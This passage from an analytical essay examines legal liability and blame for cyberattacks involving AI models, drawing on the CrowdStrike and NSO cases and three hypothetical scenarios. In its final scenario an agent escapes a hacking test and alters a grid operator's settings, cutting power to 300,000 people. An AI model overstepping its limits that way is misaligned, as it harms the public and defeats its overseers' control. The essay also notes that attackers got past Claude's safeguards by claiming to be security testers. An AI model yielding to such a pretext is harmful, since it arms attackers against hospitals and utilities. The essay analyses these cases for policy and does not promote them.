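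The European Union has gone further with a 2024 directive that makes software a product under national liability rules, which apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. A manufacturer's liability stays the same even if someone else's act contributed to the harm. Only individuals can claim, however, so a water utility would have to rely on other law.

Whatever the category, a victim has to say what was wrong with the model. A model is not obviously defective because it writes working code for both network administrators and hackers. A safeguard is easier to call defective if it fails whenever someone claims to be a security tester. The hackers described in Anthropic's 2025 disclosure got past Claude's safeguards partly by making that claim.

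### Delta against CrowdStrike

In its dispute with Delta Air Lines, the cybersecurity supplier CrowdStrike has no criminal to blame. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released a defective update that crashed 8.5 million computers. AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026) reports that Delta canceled an estimated 7,000 flights in five days, compared with about 1,500 at United. Delta put its losses at more than $500 million.

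Within days, the US transportation secretary announced an investigation of Delta, the victim, over its treatment of passengers. The Trump administration closed the investigation in June 2026 without seeking penalties, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* (2026). CrowdStrike and Microsoft also blamed Delta for its slow recovery, saying it had outdated IT systems and refused help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. United's faster recovery partly supports this argument, but Delta's old systems don't explain why CrowdStrike released a bad update.

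Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, alleging that it had sent the update to all customers at once without even minimal testing. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled that Delta could try to prove gross negligence, as Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported. Delta can also pursue a computer trespass claim, although CrowdStrike says its contract authorized it to update Delta's systems.

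Accounts of the rest of the ruling conflict. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* says Ellerbe threw out the claims of fraud, product liability and deceptive practices. ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage* says the case lost only two claims, both of which Delta had withdrawn. *Commitments and Contingencies*, in CrowdStrike's annual report, says only that the judge granted CrowdStrike's motion in part. The two companies were still gathering evidence when CrowdStrike filed that report in March 2026 and still suing each other in June.

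CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to limit any damages to the single-digit millions. A hospital usually has no contract with the company whose AI model an attacker used, so no such limit would protect that company. But the hospital would also have no contractual promises to enforce.

Those promises can matter even when criminals cause the damage. *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle For Cyber Incident Recovery* (Gross, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court revived two suits by insurers against the software supplier Blackbaud over a ransomware attack. The court held that the insurers had adequately alleged that Blackbaud breached its contracts with the customers they had insured.

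Airline passengers who sued CrowdStrike for negligence and public nuisance did worse than Delta. A federal judge dismissed their case in June 2025. According to CrowdStrike's quotation of the order, federal airline law overrides such claims even when passengers sue a supplier instead of an airline. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) affirmed the dismissal on May 20 without giving reasons.

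After insurance, CrowdStrike recorded about $178 million in expenses from the outage over two fiscal years, little more than a third of what Delta alone says it lost.

### WhatsApp against NSO

NSO's position was closer to an AI company's after an attack, because it sold a tool that its customers used against other people. WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 over malware sent through WhatsApp to about 1,400 devices. NSO argued that its government clients operated the malware, Pegasus, and collected the information.

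Hamilton rejected that defense in December 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motions for Summary Judgment, Motion for Sanctions* (2024), the federal hacking law also covers people who conspire with the intruder. As proof of intent, she cited NSO's redesign of Pegasus to evade detection after WhatsApp fixed the original weakness. She found NSO liable under the federal and California hacking laws and for breaking WhatsApp's terms of service.

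Most AI providers are in a much better position than NSO. NSO reverse-engineered WhatsApp's code to build a tool for secretly accessing phones, and it reworked the tool whenever it stopped working. A provider that sells a general-purpose model, forbids hacking and closes hackers' accounts has no comparable intent. It would come closer to NSO's position if it knowingly kept serving a customer who was attacking hospitals.

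CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* reports that a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 for its losses and about $167 million in punitive damages, but Judge Hamilton cut the punitive damages to about $4 million. According to Dawn's *Israeli firm barred from installing spyware on WhatsApp* (2025), she wrote that there had not been enough cases about smartphone surveillance for her to call NSO's conduct "particularly egregious." There are even fewer precedents for AI-assisted attacks, so a judge might also reduce the punitive damages a jury awards to an early victim.

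Hamilton also barred NSO from using WhatsApp, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025). NSO had objected that such an order could put it out of business. The order does not cover NSO's foreign government customers, who were not defendants. The US Commerce Department had already put NSO on a trade blacklist in November 2021, so officials can evidently restrict a supplier long before a court decides whether it broke the law.

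NSO is appealing the rulings on liability, the injunction and damages, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026) reports that NSO was still filing briefs in August 2026. An appeals court could therefore undo the best American precedent for holding a supplier responsible for its customers' hacking.

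Journalists whose phones were infected with Pegasus have had less success suing NSO than WhatsApp has. Staff at El Faro, a Central American news organization, suffered at least 226 infections and sued NSO in 2022. A federal court dismissed their case for the second time on September 30, 2026, and they plan to appeal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

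In these disputes, as in the Colonial lawsuits, a company's direct customers or the owner of the misused computers got further than the public did. The legal reasons varied, so this is not a rule. Relatives of a dead patient would also have a stronger claim than a delayed passenger, because courts are more willing to compensate physical injury than lost time or money. A town that went without water for three days without anyone being hurt would probably struggle to win compensation.

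### Arguments over who deserves the blame

The attacker is the only party who intended the harm, as the White House argued when it refused to blame the NSA for WannaCry. Hardly anyone disputes the attacker's guilt. But courts cannot reach many attackers, so blaming only the attacker often means nobody has to change anything.

The best evidence for blaming operators is the NCSC's finding that standard security practice could have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. Good defenses also work whichever model the attacker uses, including one that no government can regulate.

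The American Hospital Association has replied, on behalf of hospitals, that blaming operators excuses their suppliers. That argument is convincing for a small water utility with a modem it never knew about, but much less so for UnitedHealth, which could easily have afforded two-factor login.

Supporters of SB 1047 and the later federal bills argue that providers should be held responsible. A provider earns money from the model and can test it before release. If it hosts the model, it can also stop one hacker's campaign against hundreds of victims by closing an account, which no single utility can do.

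Andrew Ng's objection to SB 1047 applies here too, but a more practical objection is that blaming providers excuses neglect by infrastructure operators. A utility that left a default password in place could blame a frontier AI rather than admit its mistake to customers, and the next hacker could use a different model to exploit the same password. This is a good reason not to make providers solely responsible, but it doesn't justify giving them no responsibility, since a careless utility and a careless provider can both contribute to the same attack.

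American courts can divide responsibility among several parties, but the rules vary by state. Suppose a jury puts patients' losses at $100 million and assigns 70 percent of the fault to criminals nobody can find, 20 percent to a hospital chain and 10 percent to an AI provider. If each defendant pays only its own share, the patients collect $30 million, including $10 million from the provider. If any defendant can owe the full amount, the patients could collect all $100 million from the provider, which would then have to seek the other shares from the hospital chain and the criminals. Many states use a mix of the two rules. A rich provider could be worth suing even if most people thought it only slightly to blame.

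### A foreign state attacks small water utilities with an open-weight model

Suppose hackers working for a foreign government interrupt the water supply in 200 American towns, some of them for several days. They run an open-weight model on their own computers.

The foreign government and the utilities would probably take most of the blame, and politicians would blame each other, as they did after the Minnesota attacks. Specialists might blame the contractors who had put the controllers online. Most people would not have a specific AI company to blame. If officials said that AI had helped, AI companies in general might become less popular, but a committee would have no specific company to question about a particular release.

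The legal response would probably be sanctions, indictments of officers who would never stand trial, and more money for utilities. Days without water in 200 towns might also persuade Congress to give the EPA clear authority over cybersecurity, which the milder attacks of July 2026 had not persuaded it to do by early December. Residents might sue their utilities, but many are public bodies with some protection from lawsuits.

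The answer would change if investigators proved that the model was a recent American release. Congress could then summon the developer and ask what tests it ran before publishing the model. Supporters of government testing or licensing before release would have a much better example than any available in 2026. Proof that the model was Chinese would more likely lead to US restrictions on Chinese models, which would not stop hackers abroad from using them.

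### Criminals attack a hospital chain with a hosted American model

In this case, a ransomware gang uses an American company's model to break into a chain of 30 hospitals. The hospitals lose their records for three weeks, and several patients die. The company finds the gang's requests in its logs.

At first the public would mostly blame the gang and the hospital chain. Senators would ask the chain why a password had been enough to get in, as they asked UnitedHealth. The AI provider would get much more attention once its role became public, because reporters could quote the gang's written requests and the model's replies if they leaked or a court released them.

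Families would probably sue both the chain and the provider, but they would have to connect the model to the attack and the attack to a death. If an attack raises deaths from three in a hundred patients to four, as McGlave and colleagues estimated, roughly one in four of the patients who died would otherwise have survived. That statistic alone would not be enough, because a civil plaintiff generally has to show a probability above one half that the attack caused the death. A family would also need evidence about its own relative, such as a blood test that came too late.

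Legislators don't have to prove that an attack caused any individual death, so they could act on the statistics. This scenario gives them the best reason to require AI providers to monitor for misuse, keep logs and report attacks that a person directed. Binding security rules for hospitals would also become more likely, although the industry would oppose them as it has before.

Blame would depend mostly on what the provider knew before the attack. If its staff had never seen a warning sign, it could say that criminals had deceived it and that it had taken reasonable care. A jury might well find the provider negligent if its monitoring had flagged the account two weeks earlier and nobody had closed it. That would not show that the provider had conspired with the gang, and NSO's conduct was much worse, but few politicians would want to defend the provider.

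### A company's agent enters a grid operator's systems during a test

In this scenario, an AI company is testing how well an agent can hack. A configuration error connects the test to the internet, and the agent breaks into the control center of a regional grid operator. It changes some settings before anyone notices, and 300,000 people lose power for an evening.

Nearly everyone would blame the AI company. No criminal would have used the model to cause the harm, and after the Hugging Face breach the company could hardly claim that such an escape was unforeseeable. Regulators would still examine the grid operator, which must follow binding security standards and could be fined for violating them. The AI company might point to the operator's weak defenses, as CrowdStrike pointed to Delta's old computers, but they would be a poor excuse for the break-in.

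The legal response would probably be faster than in the other two cases. The Commerce Department got a model taken offline in June 2026 without a new law, and it could do so again if it had an export-control reason or some other legal basis. The grid operator would sue for negligence. A criminal case would be harder, because the federal hacking law requires intentional access and courts have not settled whether a company intends what its agent does unprompted. Congress would have bills ready, including the SAFE AI Act, which has a clause on unintended actions.

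The company would be in a much stronger position if the grid operator had agreed to the test. The agent would then have had permission to enter at least some of the systems, and the dispute would be about whether it exceeded that permission. The contract might also limit the damages, as CrowdStrike hopes its contract with Delta will. Customers who lost power would not have signed such a contract, but they would probably have trouble recovering anything from either company unless someone had been hurt.
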